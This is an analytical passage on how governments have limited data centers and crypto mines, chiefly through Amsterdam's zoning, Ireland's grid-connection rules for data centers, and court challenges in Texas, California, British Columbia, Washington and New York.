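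Another objection was that a limit on capacity creates a scarce right, which a government must distribute openly, giving every company an equal chance to obtain it. Singapore dealt with a similar problem by holding a competition. Amsterdam answered that a zoning plan does not hand out rights, and that this one gave officials no power to approve newcomers, so there was nothing to distribute. On this point, a complete ban on newcomers was therefore easier to defend than a small quota would have been.

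The objections changed the plan. The city dropped the draft's exception for projects with a direct "Amsterdam interest" after objectors said the term was unclear. It also moved the cutoff for existing projects from July 1 to December 28, 2023. Two of the operators got much of what they wanted. Switch received its permit for a data center whose connection it wanted to raise from 10 to 30 MVA. Global Switch was allowed to expand to 65,900 square meters, and the regional environment agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied (2025), later granted it a permit for new data halls and a substation.

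Companies could appeal against the plan until July 31, 2025, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

### A full grid in 2026

TenneT declared a "code red" for the grid at the end of 2024. In principle, large users in Amsterdam can get no new or bigger connections until about 2032, so even if the city lifted its ban, a new data center would have no electricity for years. Since April 2024, the national regulator's rules have also let grid companies move housing, schools, health care and emergency services up the waiting list, but not commercial data centers.

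The restrictions do not release capacity that data centers have already reserved. In 2024, data centers in Amsterdam had contracts for 150 MW, but their recorded peak use was about 100 MW. Operators say they need the margin to grow and cover peaks. In its objection, Switch had asked the city to count only physical congestion, when the cables are full, and not contractual congestion, when customers have reserved all the capacity. The difference matters to housing developers on the waiting list because some of the reserved power may go unused for years.

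The towers in the port show how long such reservations can last. The minister believed the developer had arranged its connection around 2019, before the waiting list existed, and said the project would inevitably affect other development in the city. The province granted the environmental permits in July 2025, and opponents appealed. The towers were still unbuilt as of April 2026, though Microsoft had agreed to take all their capacity. The minister saw no way to withdraw the permit unless new legislation applied to it.

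Grove still maintains that data centers are a solution to grid congestion and not its cause, according to the property association magazine NVM (2026). Grove's association had told Amsterdam that data centers strengthen the local network by building their own substations. The city replied, more convincingly, that a private substation spares Liander's equipment but draws on the same overloaded TenneT grid.

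The environment agency has continued to issue construction permits. In mid-2026, it approved two EdgeConneX data centers in Schiphol-Rijk, one of Haarlemmermeer's designated zones, as recorded in Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied's *Vergunning verleend* (2026) and a second notice of the same name. In July, it published a draft decision to permit a large Equinix site in southeast Amsterdam, for which Equinix had submitted plans before the city's moratorium. By August, more than 500 people had joined a campaign against the project, arguing that it would bring no benefit to the area, according to Dutch News' *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026).

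## Refusing grid connections: Dublin

A lack of grid capacity was the main obstacle to new data centers in Dublin from the start, whereas in Amsterdam it reinforced limits that the city was already writing into its zoning plan. From 2021, even a developer with a site and planning permission in Dublin had almost no chance of getting a new grid connection.

EirGrid operates Ireland's high-voltage transmission system, and ESB Networks operates the distribution system that serves most customers. EirGrid's *Data Centre Customer Application Form* (2026) is for connections at 110 kilovolts (kV) and above, so the largest data centers apply to EirGrid. The developer requests a maximum import capacity (MIC), the most power the site may draw from the grid. If the network can supply it, the operator makes an offer, and the developer secures the capacity by signing a connection agreement.

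The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) can direct both companies on how to treat applications. It is an independent regulator that answers to a parliamentary committee, not a minister. It has a legal duty to protect the security of the electricity supply, which it relied on when it restricted data centers.

### Why Dublin ran short

Data centers' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the CRU. In Dublin and neighboring County Meath, they accounted for roughly half of all metered electricity use. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, reports that 97% of the country's data centers are in Dublin.

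Data centers could cluster in Dublin partly because the city had spare grid capacity. According to EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), this capacity came from several high-voltage circuits built into and around the city in the 1970s and 1980s, including two 400 kV lines from the Moneypoint power station in the west. Data centers have since taken most of it. They now hold contracts for about 2,000 MW nationally, and would account for nearly a third of Ireland's demand if they used their full contracted capacity.

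The Irish grid is also small. Peak demand on the whole island is about 7,500 MW, and only a few direct-current cables link it to other countries, so a sudden change in demand disturbs it more than it would a large continental grid. When the voltage dips, many data centers stop drawing power from the grid almost immediately and resume later. EirGrid reports that these drops in demand have already disturbed the frequency of the whole system. It also warns that the rapidly varying demand of AI data centers could threaten stability.

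### The direction of November 2021

EirGrid's first data center policy dates from June 2019. Under that policy and a 2020 update, a data center in a congested part of the grid could connect on flexible terms but got guaranteed capacity only after installing its own generation, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). The law firm Philip Lee notes that on-site generation was still optional and that the rules did not limit where data centers could connect.

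By mid-2021 data centers were using about 14% of Ireland's electricity. Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications* reported that the CRU considered three options: doing nothing and risking shortages, pausing new data centers, or giving the network companies new criteria for judging applications. It chose the new criteria and issued them on November 23, 2021, as direction CRU/21/124. Data Centre Review's *CRU issues new criteria for data centre grid connection applications* (2021) reported that the CRU had decided against a moratorium but "reserves the right to impose" one later to protect the electricity supply.

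The direction told EirGrid and ESB Networks to consider:

- **Location.** Was the site in a constrained part of the network, where the lines or power stations had little capacity to spare?
- **On-site generation.** Could the applicant provide dispatchable generation or storage at least equal to its demand? Dispatchable means that the grid operator can call on it when needed, as it can with a gas turbine but not with a wind farm.
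- **Flexible demand.** Could the data center draw less from the grid on request, either by running its own generators or by using less power?

In its June proposal, the CRU had planned to use similar criteria to prioritise applications. The final direction was stricter, according to William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. The companies could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system, so even the best applicant might not get an offer. Capacity Media's *Regulator puts the brakes on Ireland’s 23bn data centre market* reported that the rules covered anyone who had not yet signed a connection contract.

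EirGrid judged the greater Dublin region to be constrained, and in early 2022 it was telling the industry to expect no new data center connections there until about 2028. Developers faced a wait of about six years, twice as long as Singapore's moratorium, and could do little to shorten it. The CRU later described this practice as a "broader regional approach" and told the grid companies to look more closely at each application and its exact location.

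The shortage also influenced planning decisions. In August 2024, South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for a data center at Grange Castle, citing insufficient grid capacity and a lack of significant on-site renewable generation. The council gave much the same reasons as the CRU's criteria, though it was applying planning law.

### The dispute over the word "moratorium"

The CRU said that its 2021 rules had "removed the need" for a moratorium, according to New Power's *Security of supply risk*. The government likewise said in a March 2024 parliamentary answer that the rules "did not constitute a moratorium" and had only introduced new criteria (Oireachtas, 2024).

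Many others disagreed. William Fry wrote that the criteria were so onerous that they amounted to a de facto moratorium. Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* called the regime "moratorium style", and environmental groups and newspapers often called it a moratorium without qualification. As late as July 2026, *Ireland’s data center electricity consumption rises 360% in ten years* (Collins, 2026) referred to a moratorium on new grid connections.

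The term de facto moratorium is accurate for Dublin, where nearly all the industry was located and a developer who wanted to build had almost no chance of getting a connection. It overstates the restrictions in the rest of the country. The government was right about the wording of the direction, since developers anywhere in Ireland could still apply. DLA Piper says that the companies made few new offers in these years, rather than none.

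Whether the refusals were called a moratorium mattered legally because a declared moratorium would have conflicted with government policy, which supported data centers as part of the country's enterprise strategy. DLA Piper points out that the network companies also have obligations under Irish and EU law to give customers access to the grid. A company that turns down an applicant after studying the local network can probably defend its decision more easily than one that refuses a whole industry.

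Avoiding the word "moratorium" kept Ireland looking open to investors, but the 2021 direction left them uncertain because it had no end date and gave officials no task to complete. The CRU asked for evidence in 2022, reviewed it in 2023, held a consultation in 2024 and published a proposed decision in February 2025. It adopted the final version on December 12, 2025, more than four years after the direction.

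### Existing contracts and on-site gas

The restriction did not stop data centers that had already signed contracts from growing. A data center can grow into its contracted capacity over many years without asking EirGrid for more, so demand kept rising while new applicants waited. The CRU expected data centers to use 9.4 billion kWh in 2025, equal to a constant load of about 1,070 MW, or little more than half of the 2,000 MW they have under contract.

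EirGrid forecasts that contracts already signed will raise data centers' electricity use to 14.6 billion kWh by 2034, or 31% of national demand. Permanently refusing all new connections would therefore still have allowed that use to grow by more than half from its 2025 level. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee heard a projection of about 35% of national demand by 2035.

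A developer without a contract could try to avoid the electricity grid by connecting to the gas network and generating power on site. The Irish term for such a facility is an "islanded" data center. It would not overload Dublin's power lines, but it would burn gas around the clock and make Ireland's climate targets harder to meet. According to Matheson, the CRU's 2025 decision confirmed that islanded data centers conflict with national policy. However, the decision set no specific rules for data centers applying to connect to the gas network.

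The CRU has since tried to manage the demand for gas. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reported in September that data centers would get cheaper gas if they accepted that their supply might be interrupted. By the CRU's analysis, 17 planned data centers alone would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more than Ireland has. The regulator warned that it would be hard to find enough gas in extreme cold. Interruptible contracts would save gas on such days, but electricity demand also peaks in cold weather. A data center whose generator had no second fuel might therefore lose its own power supply when the grid was least able to replace it.

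### The decision of December 2025

The 2025 decision, officially the Large Energy Users Connection Policy, applies only to data centers in spite of its name. The CRU singled them out because their demand grows quickly and hardly varies between day and night. The new rules divide them by MIC:

| | Under 1 MVA | 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | 10 MVA or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching generation or storage | None | Enough to cover the full MIC | Enough to cover the full MIC |
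| How it connects | Not applicable | Normally behind the data center's own meter | Through its own grid connection and meter |
| New renewable supply | None | At least 80% of yearly demand | At least 80% of yearly demand |
| Effect of a constrained location | Companies must take it into account | EirGrid will not process the application | EirGrid will not process the application |

The last row combines the CRU's decision with EirGrid's own rules for sites that connect to the transmission system. The companies add up applications from the same project, so a developer cannot avoid the requirements by dividing a 30 MVA data center into several small ones.

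The generators must sell electricity into the wholesale market and be available to the grid operator. Ordinary backup diesel generators do not qualify, because their permits limit how many hours they may run. In return, data centers that meet the requirements are exempt from the mandatory cuts that grid operators can order in an emergency. William Fry adds that they could still lose power if a crisis forced the operators to disconnect customers generally.

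The renewable requirement was a surprise because the CRU had left it out of the proposed decision. The power must come from new projects in the Republic of Ireland that have not received support under existing state schemes. A data center can build wind or solar farms itself or sign long-term contracts with companies that do. It must reach 80% within six years of first drawing power.

RTÉ, the national broadcaster, explained that the other 20% could come from gas or diesel turbines. The 80% is an annual total, so a data center may depend on gas through a windless week and make up the difference when it is windy. The generator built to match the data center can also supply other customers.

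Lawyers disagreed at first about whether the new rules covered existing applications. William Fry wrote that they did. In practice, according to its documents, EirGrid still assesses applications from before December 12, 2025, under the 2021 direction.

### What a 100 MVA applicant must provide

A company that wants to open a 100 MVA data center first needs dispatchable generation that can cover the full 100 MVA after de-rating, a reduction that allows for the times when a plant is out of service. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) gives the example of a 30 MVA data center, which needs about 34.8 MW of generation. At the same ratio, a 100 MVA data center needs about 116 MW, though the exact figure depends on the de-rating factors for the technology and size of the units.

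It must also find renewable power. If the data center ran at full load all year, it would use about 876 million kWh, and 80% of that is about 701 million. A wind farm that produces 30% of its maximum output over a year would need a capacity of about 267 MW to supply that. Grid operators sometimes order wind farms to reduce their output, and EirGrid requires applicants to allow for this. If the wind farm lost a tenth of its output this way, the company would need almost 300 MW.

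The company can count the wind farm toward the 100 MVA of reliable capacity, but only at its de-rated value, which is low because the wind may not blow when demand peaks. If a 267 MW wind farm counted at 10% of its capacity, or about 27 MW, the dispatchable plant would have to cover the other 73 MW, and its required size would fall from 116 to about 85 MW.

The plant needs its own connection close to the data center, which EirGrid interprets as at the same connection point or on the same local section of the network. The data center pays network charges on all the electricity it uses, with no discount for the plant's output. The plant must also take part in Ireland's capacity market, which pays power stations to be available, but it can bid only for one-year contracts. Other new plants can get ten-year contracts, so Matheson thinks data center developers are at a disadvantage. The CRU set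 the one-year limit because customers might otherwise pay for years for a plant whose data center never opened.

The developer must file at least three linked applications, for the data center, the dispatchable plant and the renewable supply. The plant needs full planning permission before it can enter EirGrid's process for generators. The data center needs only a valid planning application at first, but the developer cannot accept a connection offer until the data center has full permission and the period for challenging it in court has passed. A developer may therefore have to design a power station and get permission for it before knowing whether EirGrid will connect the data center.

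If the plant and the renewable projects already have connection offers, EirGrid expects to take about seven and a half months to make the data center an offer. If they are applying at the same time, it may take up to 18 months. The company then has two months to accept.

These obligations last as long as the data center is connected. It cannot start up, or increase its load, until the matching generation is ready. If the plant is out of service much more often than others of its type, EirGrid can recalculate the plant's value and reduce the data center's MIC. It can also reduce the MIC if the renewable supply falls short in the seventh year or later. For example, if the wind farms supplied only 526 million kWh, they would meet 60% of the data center's demand. That would be 80% of the demand of a 75 MVA data center, so the company could lose a quarter of its connection. EirGrid may also terminate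 the agreement.

### Where the applicant could build

The CRU had asked the network companies to publish their application process by March 31, 2026, but EirGrid did not publish its documents until May 20. They allow no applications in constrained areas and describe greater Dublin as "fully constrained". Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* also describes the city as entirely constrained at present. The CRU had told the companies to move away from a regional approach, but applications in Dublin are still not allowed.

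New data centers cannot connect in Dublin partly because each must bring a generator, and EirGrid cannot connect more generators to the city's 110 kV and 220 kV networks. When a fault such as a damaged cable causes a short circuit, current surges toward it, and circuit breakers have to interrupt the surge. Every conventional generator nearby adds to the current, which in Dublin can already exceed what some breakers can handle.

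Batteries produce much less fault current than gas turbines, but a battery that runs for a few hours has a low de-rated value, so the company would need far more than 116 MW of them. EirGrid also says that large flows of power would overload lines and transformers around the city. It plans to relieve both problems with new 400 kV lines, some of which are about to move from the permission stage to construction, but it gives no date for reopening Dublin to new connections.

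The 100 MVA applicant would have to look west or south, where EirGrid estimates that Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take between 50 and 100 MW, and perhaps more where a wind or solar farm shares the connection point. The applicant would therefore need all the capacity in one of these places. A load this large also has to connect at 220 kV or more, and many substations at that level have years of other work scheduled. EirGrid advises developers to assume they cannot connect before the mid-2030s. With the six-year allowance, the renewable requirement would not fully apply until the early 2040s.

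EirGrid found that developers were interested in building another 6,000 MW of data centers in Ireland, so even 300 MW would meet only a twentieth of the potential demand. The government's Large Energy User Action Plan, announced in January 2026, aims to make more room by placing very large users near renewable generation in "green energy parks". The government expects most of this to happen after 2030.

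### The challenge to the new rules

Three environmental groups, Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth, asked the High Court in March 2026 to review the CRU's decision. According to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026), they argue that the decision breaches Ireland's climate law by increasing emissions and committing the country to fossil fuels for the long term. On April 27, the court allowed the case to proceed.

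The CRU had anticipated part of this argument. TechCentral.ie's *Even when it’s not about data centres, it’s about data centres* quotes the CRU as arguing that the climate act did not give it "a sufficient legal basis" to require specific emissions cuts or offsets from applicants. The case could therefore affect which climate conditions an energy regulator may attach to a grid connection. EirGrid warned in its May rules that applicants who went ahead while the case was pending did so at their own risk.

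### The first year

Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, welcomed the decision in December 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. By October 2026 the industry was complaining again, saying that grid connection delays were deterring developers from investing in Ireland, according to the Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*.

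No developer appears to have announced a connection under the new rules yet. Even a company that applied on the day EirGrid published its process, with all its generation already approved, could not expect an offer before January 2027.

A lobbyist told the newspaper that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the industry's problems. The CRU could drop the generation requirement, which would remove one reason for refusing data centers in Dublin. But the data centers would then add to the risk of national shortages that led to the 2021 direction, and EirGrid would still have to build new lines before the city could take much more load.

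## How courts have treated challenges to pauses on mining and data centers

The Irish case is unusual because the challengers are environmental groups that object to a regulator reopening the grid to data centers. Most challengers are companies that want to build. They argue that the government lacked the power to impose a pause, singled out their industry, followed an unfair procedure, or took their property without compensation.

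Companies challenging these pauses have done best when they could show that the government had exceeded its legal powers or that officials had skipped a required step. Judges have seldom asked whether a pause was good policy, and they have given little weight to lost profits.

### The power to impose a pause

American counties often have little authority over land use, so they may lack the power to pause construction. Texas gives zoning powers to its cities but generally not to its counties. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reports that almost half of the state's planned data centers would be built outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones.

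In May 2026, Hill County, in rural North Texas, approved a moratorium of up to one year, apparently the first by any Texas county. On May 27 the developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million in federal court. It said that it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers", and that the delay might keep it from meeting the state's requirements for requesting a grid connection.

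Eight days later, the county commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium and replace it with a checklist of requirements for developers. County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the commissioners, thought the checklist was more legally defensible. He still called the moratorium a success because some of the less honest developers had left and the county had learned of projects it hadn't known about. The suit was dismissed after the repeal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*, so no judge decided whether the county had the power it had claimed. The same article reported in August that Governor Greg Abbott had since imposed a moratorium on data center approvals, though it was unclear whether this affected RCM Hill's project.

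A Texas county can still delay a project through ordinary review. In July 2026, a Hood County judge dismissed a lawsuit in which developers sought automatic approval of two data centers, and the county continued reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

The county board in Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month data center moratorium in May 2026, but the state's attorney, the county's chief prosecutor and legal adviser, then declared it invalid. Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, reported in early July that the county might vote as soon as August on a $5 billion data center planned by Hut 8.

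Some states rule out local moratoria. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a township's power to regulate development did not include a power to suspend it. Virginia's highest court had reached a similar result in 1975, when it struck down Fairfax County's suspension of new site plans. Local governments in both states can still change their permanent zoning, as Loudoun County, Virginia, did, but West Virginia's 2025 law takes that option away from its local governments too.

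State laws that allow moratoria may set conditions on them. In California, a county can adopt an emergency moratorium without the usual notice and hearings, but only if it finds a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. In September 2026, a court found that Imperial County had not provided enough evidence of such a threat to support its emergency freeze on data centers (Dodd 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). This appears to be the first court ruling against an American data center moratorium. Other counties could avoid the same problem by collecting evidence first or using the slower procedure, but a county that acts before any data center exists may find it hard to prove that the threat is immediate.

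### British Columbia's suspension of grid connections

The most complete court test of a pause on computing comes from Canada. Conifex Timber, a forestry company that also produces electricity, planned to build computing sites in northern British Columbia, at first to mine cryptocurrency and later to serve AI companies. In April 2022 it asked BC Hydro, the government-owned utility that supplies about 95% of the province's electricity, to connect two 150 MW sites at Salmon Valley and Ashton Creek.

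BC Hydro had predicted in December 2021 that it would have surplus energy until about 2031, but it based that forecast on data from before the surge in mining. Its chief witness later estimated that miners' requests totaled 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough to supply 1.5 million homes, while the utility served only 2 million.

On December 21, 2022, the provincial cabinet ordered the British Columbia Utilities Commission, which regulates BC Hydro, to relieve the utility of its duty to connect new or pending cryptocurrency mines for 18 months. The commission had ten days to comply and did so in seven. The suspension affected 21 projects, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The cabinet's order named four of them, including two Conifex sites that BC Hydro removed from its connection queue in January 2023. The suspension did not affect a smaller Conifex site at Mackenzie, for which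 the company had applied a year earlier.

Conifex asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court, to review the order. Justice Tammen upheld it on February 2, 2024. The province's Utilities Commission Act lets the cabinet direct the commission to use any of its powers, and the commission can relieve a utility of its duty to serve a customer. Tammen thought it reasonable for the cabinet to "move swiftly" while it studied the consequences of supplying so much electricity to one industry, but added that a "complete moratorium" would need new legislation.

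In May 2024, the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia passed the *Energy Statutes Amendment Act, 2024*, which lets the cabinet regulate electricity service to cryptocurrency miners directly. On June 28, the day the first suspension ended, the cabinet used this power to impose a second 18-month suspension.

Conifex appealed Tammen's ruling and lost again on March 3, 2025. Riley (2025) wrote the judgment for a unanimous panel of three in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*. The panel reviewed the cabinet's order for reasonableness. Under this standard, judges ask whether the cabinet could reasonably have read the statute as allowing the order, rather than comparing the order with their own reading of the statute. They presume that the order is valid, and the challenger has to show that it conflicts with the statute's purpose or exceeds the powers the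 statute gives.

Canada's Supreme Court had confirmed this standard a few months earlier, in *Auer v. Auer* (2024). Under the previous test, a challenger had to show that a regulation was "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to the statute's purpose. The new standard should make challenges somewhat easier, but Conifex still lost on every point. Judges remain unwilling to consider whether a regulation will work or what political motives lie behind it.

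The ruling is strong support for a pause by a provincial cabinet, but it depends on an unusually broad statute. The commission must follow the cabinet's direction "despite" any other provision of the act, with one exception that did not apply. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that British Columbia's government often intervenes in utility matters this way, sometimes controversially. A government elsewhere would need similar power over its regulator.

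### Singling out miners

Conifex's strongest argument was that the province had cut off one kind of customer because of how that customer used electricity. A utility usually has a monopoly in its area and in return must serve everybody there at fair rates. British Columbia's act therefore forbids "undue discrimination" among customers. Conifex argued that the cabinet could not direct the commission to discriminate when the commission itself had no power to do so.

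Some old cases supported the company. In 1907, Canada's Supreme Court rejected a city bylaw that charged distilleries more for water than other businesses. In 1951, an Ontario court stopped the city of Cornwall from cutting off water to a rendering plant because the public objected to its smell.

But none of these cities had argued that the customer was more expensive to supply. In its own rulings, the commission distinguished customers by how they used electricity. In 2017 it refused to create a special rate for people with low incomes, because poverty is a personal characteristic. It had earlier allowed a separate rate for ships that plug in at port, because their demand differs from other customers' demand.

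Miners' demand was also unusually large. At 95% use, the two Conifex sites would have consumed about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, while no existing BC Hydro customer used more than 1 million at a single site. Together, the sites would have taken almost half the expected output of the Site C dam, which the province was building for about $16 billion.

Conifex replied that it would pay the full cost of connecting its sites, so other customers would lose nothing. Riley answered that this assumed an unlimited supply of electricity. Even if Conifex paid for its connections, BC Hydro might have had to spend money on unplanned new supply, such as another dam, which would raise everyone's rates. In Plattsburgh, however, regulators had dealt with a similar problem by charging miners separately instead of refusing them service.

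Riley gave a second, broader reason for upholding the order. The cabinet is responsible for energy policy and is not limited to the factors that bind the commission. It could pause service for "any number of policy reasons", as long as the order did not conflict with the act's wider aims. On this reasoning, the province could have won even if the order had been unduly discriminatory.

Conifex later exposed a weakness in the first reason. In May 2024 it told BC Hydro that it would use the two sites for AI instead of mining and asked to keep its applications unchanged. A 300 MW AI site running around the clock would put about the same burden on the grid as a 300 MW mine, so a cabinet concerned only with electricity use would have had little reason to stop one and allow the other. The court did not have to resolve this, and said the commission was probably the right body to decide whether the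 sites could return to the queue.

American judges heard a similar complaint in Grant County, Washington, where a public utility charged miners more but kept connecting them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020), the utility reported that miners had requested 1,500 MW in 2017, when its average load was 600 MW. The miners said the utility had inflated the figure by counting companies that weren't serious.

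In August 2018 the utility created a class called Evolving Industries, with its own rate schedule. Staff decided which industries belonged in it by considering whether regulation could suddenly make an industry unviable, whether the industry depended on one unproven product, and whether its existing and requested load exceeded 5% of the utility's total, or about 30 MW. The utility also created a second connection queue and promised to serve all traditional customers before anyone in that queue. For a miner behind many other applicants, this could have much the same effect as a pause.

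Under Grant County's rates, large miners would eventually pay 7.9 cents per kilowatt-hour and small ones 13.7 cents, according to Northwest News Network. The miners sued in December 2018. They argued that the rates burdened trade between states, which the US Constitution generally protects from local interference even when Congress has passed no relevant law. They also said that the rates would destroy their industry if other utilities copied them.

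The district court rejected this argument in March 2020. It found that the utility treated miners from Washington and from other states alike, and wrote that the rule on interstate trade "does not protect an industry's profit margin, structure, or even its existence". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed the result in *Cytline, LLC v. Public Utility District No. 2* (2021). It found that the utility had acted because of a sudden influx of requests and did not intend to discriminate against other states. The Ninth Circuit's short ruling does not bind later courts, so it is a weaker precedent than Conifex.

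### The right to a hearing

Conifex also objected that it had not been given a hearing. The commission must normally hold one before it relieves a utility of its duty to serve a customer, but the cabinet had ordered the commission to act within ten days without a hearing. Both courts held that the cabinet could do this. Riley observed that a hearing would have served no purpose because the commission had to reach the same result whatever Conifex said.

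The logic is sound but hard on Conifex, which had two applications under study. The order named both, and nobody was required at any stage to hear the company's objections first. Conifex could have asked for permission to appeal the commission's order but had not done so.

The Grant County utility had given miners much more opportunity to object. Its commissioners discussed the new rates at eleven public meetings over ten months, and its staff met separately with the mining companies. The miners still argued that the procedure was inadequate because the rate schedule, though general in form, applied only to them.

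The miners' argument depended on a distinction in American law between decisions about particular people and general rules. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court required a hearing for a few property owners whom the city had taxed for paving their street, because the amount depended on each owner's circumstances. But when officials make a general rule for the future, the Constitution does not usually require them to hear each person it affects. The district court saw some merit in the miners' comparison with *Londoner*, but followed other Supreme Court decisions that treat setting rates as a kind of legislation.

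Unlike the district court, the appeals court held that customers of public utilities in Washington have a protected interest in rates that are not arbitrary. It still ruled against the miners because it found that eleven meetings had given them due process.

Developers have since made related arguments against American data center moratoria. Bommarito counted at least 222 local moratoria by April 2026, most of them on data centers. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centers, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Companies have filed federal suits in several parts of the country claiming that city and county moratoria expressly target them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. In one, a cryptocurrency miner accused Hawkins, Tennessee, of violating its rights to due process and equal protection.

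Equal protection claims are hard to win because governments can generally treat businesses differently for any rational reason, and demand for electricity is an obvious one. To win a due process claim, a developer must first show that the government took away a protected property interest. An applicant usually has such an interest in a permit only when the law requires officials to approve a project that meets set conditions, so a developer whose data center was allowed as of right has a better case than one who needed a discretionary permit.

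A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's suit against a data center moratorium, partly because the complaint was inconsistent about what kind of property interest the developer was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. This may be the Hawkins case. The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the developer can correct the complaint and sue again. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether the moratorium was lawful.

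### Greenidge's air permit

Courts demand more of officials who refuse a particular company's application than of officials who make a general rule. The best example is the dispute over Greenidge, the Bitcoin-mining power station in New York's Finger Lakes. The state's 2022 moratorium did not cover the plant's application.

The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) refused to renew the plant's air permit on June 30, 2022, almost five months before the moratorium became law. DEC relied on the 2019 climate act, which sets a two-step test. An agency must first consider whether a decision would be inconsistent with the state's emissions limits or interfere with meeting them. If it would, the agency must justify the decision in detail and identify alternatives or ways to reduce the emissions.

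Greenidge appealed within the department. In September 2023 an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears such disputes, agreed that the DEC could refuse a permit under the act and that this one was inconsistent with the limits. But the judge also found that the department still had to consider whether renewal was justified and whether changes to the plant could solve the problem. The plant's cryptocurrency mining could count in deciding whether renewal was justified. The DEC nevertheless found no further reasons to hold a hearing and issued its final refusal on May 8, 2024, according to Earthjustice, which opposed the permit.

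Greenidge sued in August. It argued that the act gave the DEC no power to refuse permits and that the DEC had refused because it "disapproved of the end use of the electricity". On November 14, 2024, a state trial court annulled the refusal and sent the application back to the DEC, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*.

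The court held that the DEC had the power to refuse a permit on climate grounds and had reasonably found that this one was inconsistent with the limits. It also rejected the claim that officials had decided "behind closed doors" that mining was undesirable. But the department lost because it had stopped after the first step of the test and never assessed whether the project was justified.

Although it had won, Greenidge appealed the part of the ruling that confirmed the DEC's power. In February 2025 the appeals court refused to halt the DEC's new review during the appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The two sides settled that November. Greenidge agreed to apply for a permit with new emissions limits, and the DEC accepted that those limits would satisfy the climate act. The appeal formally ended in February 2026, so the ruling on the DEC's power still stands, but it carries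 limited weight because it comes from a single trial court.

Greenidge said the settlement would reduce its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030 and its actual emissions by 25%. Judging by Earthjustice's earlier estimate, the old permit allowed about 640,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, so the new limit would be about 360,000 tons. Earthjustice objected in *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* that the plant could now pollute for at least five more years.

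The state spent more than three years trying to refuse one permit, then agreed to a smaller version of the same operation. A moratorium avoids much of this work because it postpones the decision on every application at once. But an agency that wants to reject a project permanently will eventually have to justify the refusal under the test its statute sets.

### Compensation for a temporary ban

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property. Courts have extended this to rules that restrict land use so severely that they amount to a taking. A developer may therefore argue that even a lawful moratorium entitles it to compensation.

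The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. Runoff from construction was clouding Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. The regional planning agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it wrote a plan. People who had bought lots to build houses on argued that the agency owed them compensation for that period.

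The Tahoe owners relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the court had held that a government must generally pay when it permanently deprives land of all economic use. They argued that the same rule should apply to the 32 months in which they could do almost nothing with their land.

The court rejected this argument six to three. The majority reasoned that judges must consider a property's whole life, not just the months of a ban, because land regains its value when the ban ends. It also worried that if planners had to pay for every delay, as the owners wanted, they might rush their decisions or give up on planning, and owners would have a reason to build quickly before new rules arrived.

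Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a government may still have to compensate owners for a temporary ban. Courts must apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism, but it set no time limit. In dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that later restrictions had kept the owners from building for almost six years in all. He argued that, for them, this was no different from the government taking a six-year lease.

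A data center developer would usually have a weaker claim than the Tahoe owners. A pause on data centers leaves the land available for farming, housing or warehouses where zoning allows. Many developers also don't own the site yet. RCM Hill had only contracts to buy land in Hill County, though it could argue that those contracts were valuable property too.

A developer's stronger argument would be its investment, since a company that has bought land, ordered equipment and reserved grid capacity could lose far more from a year's delay than the owner of an empty lot. But in the Grant County case, the appeals court cited *Penn Central* for the rule that a fall in property value alone does not establish a taking, and it gave no constitutional protection to the miners' profits or investments. No court appears to have ordered a government to compensate a company for a pause on mining or data centers.

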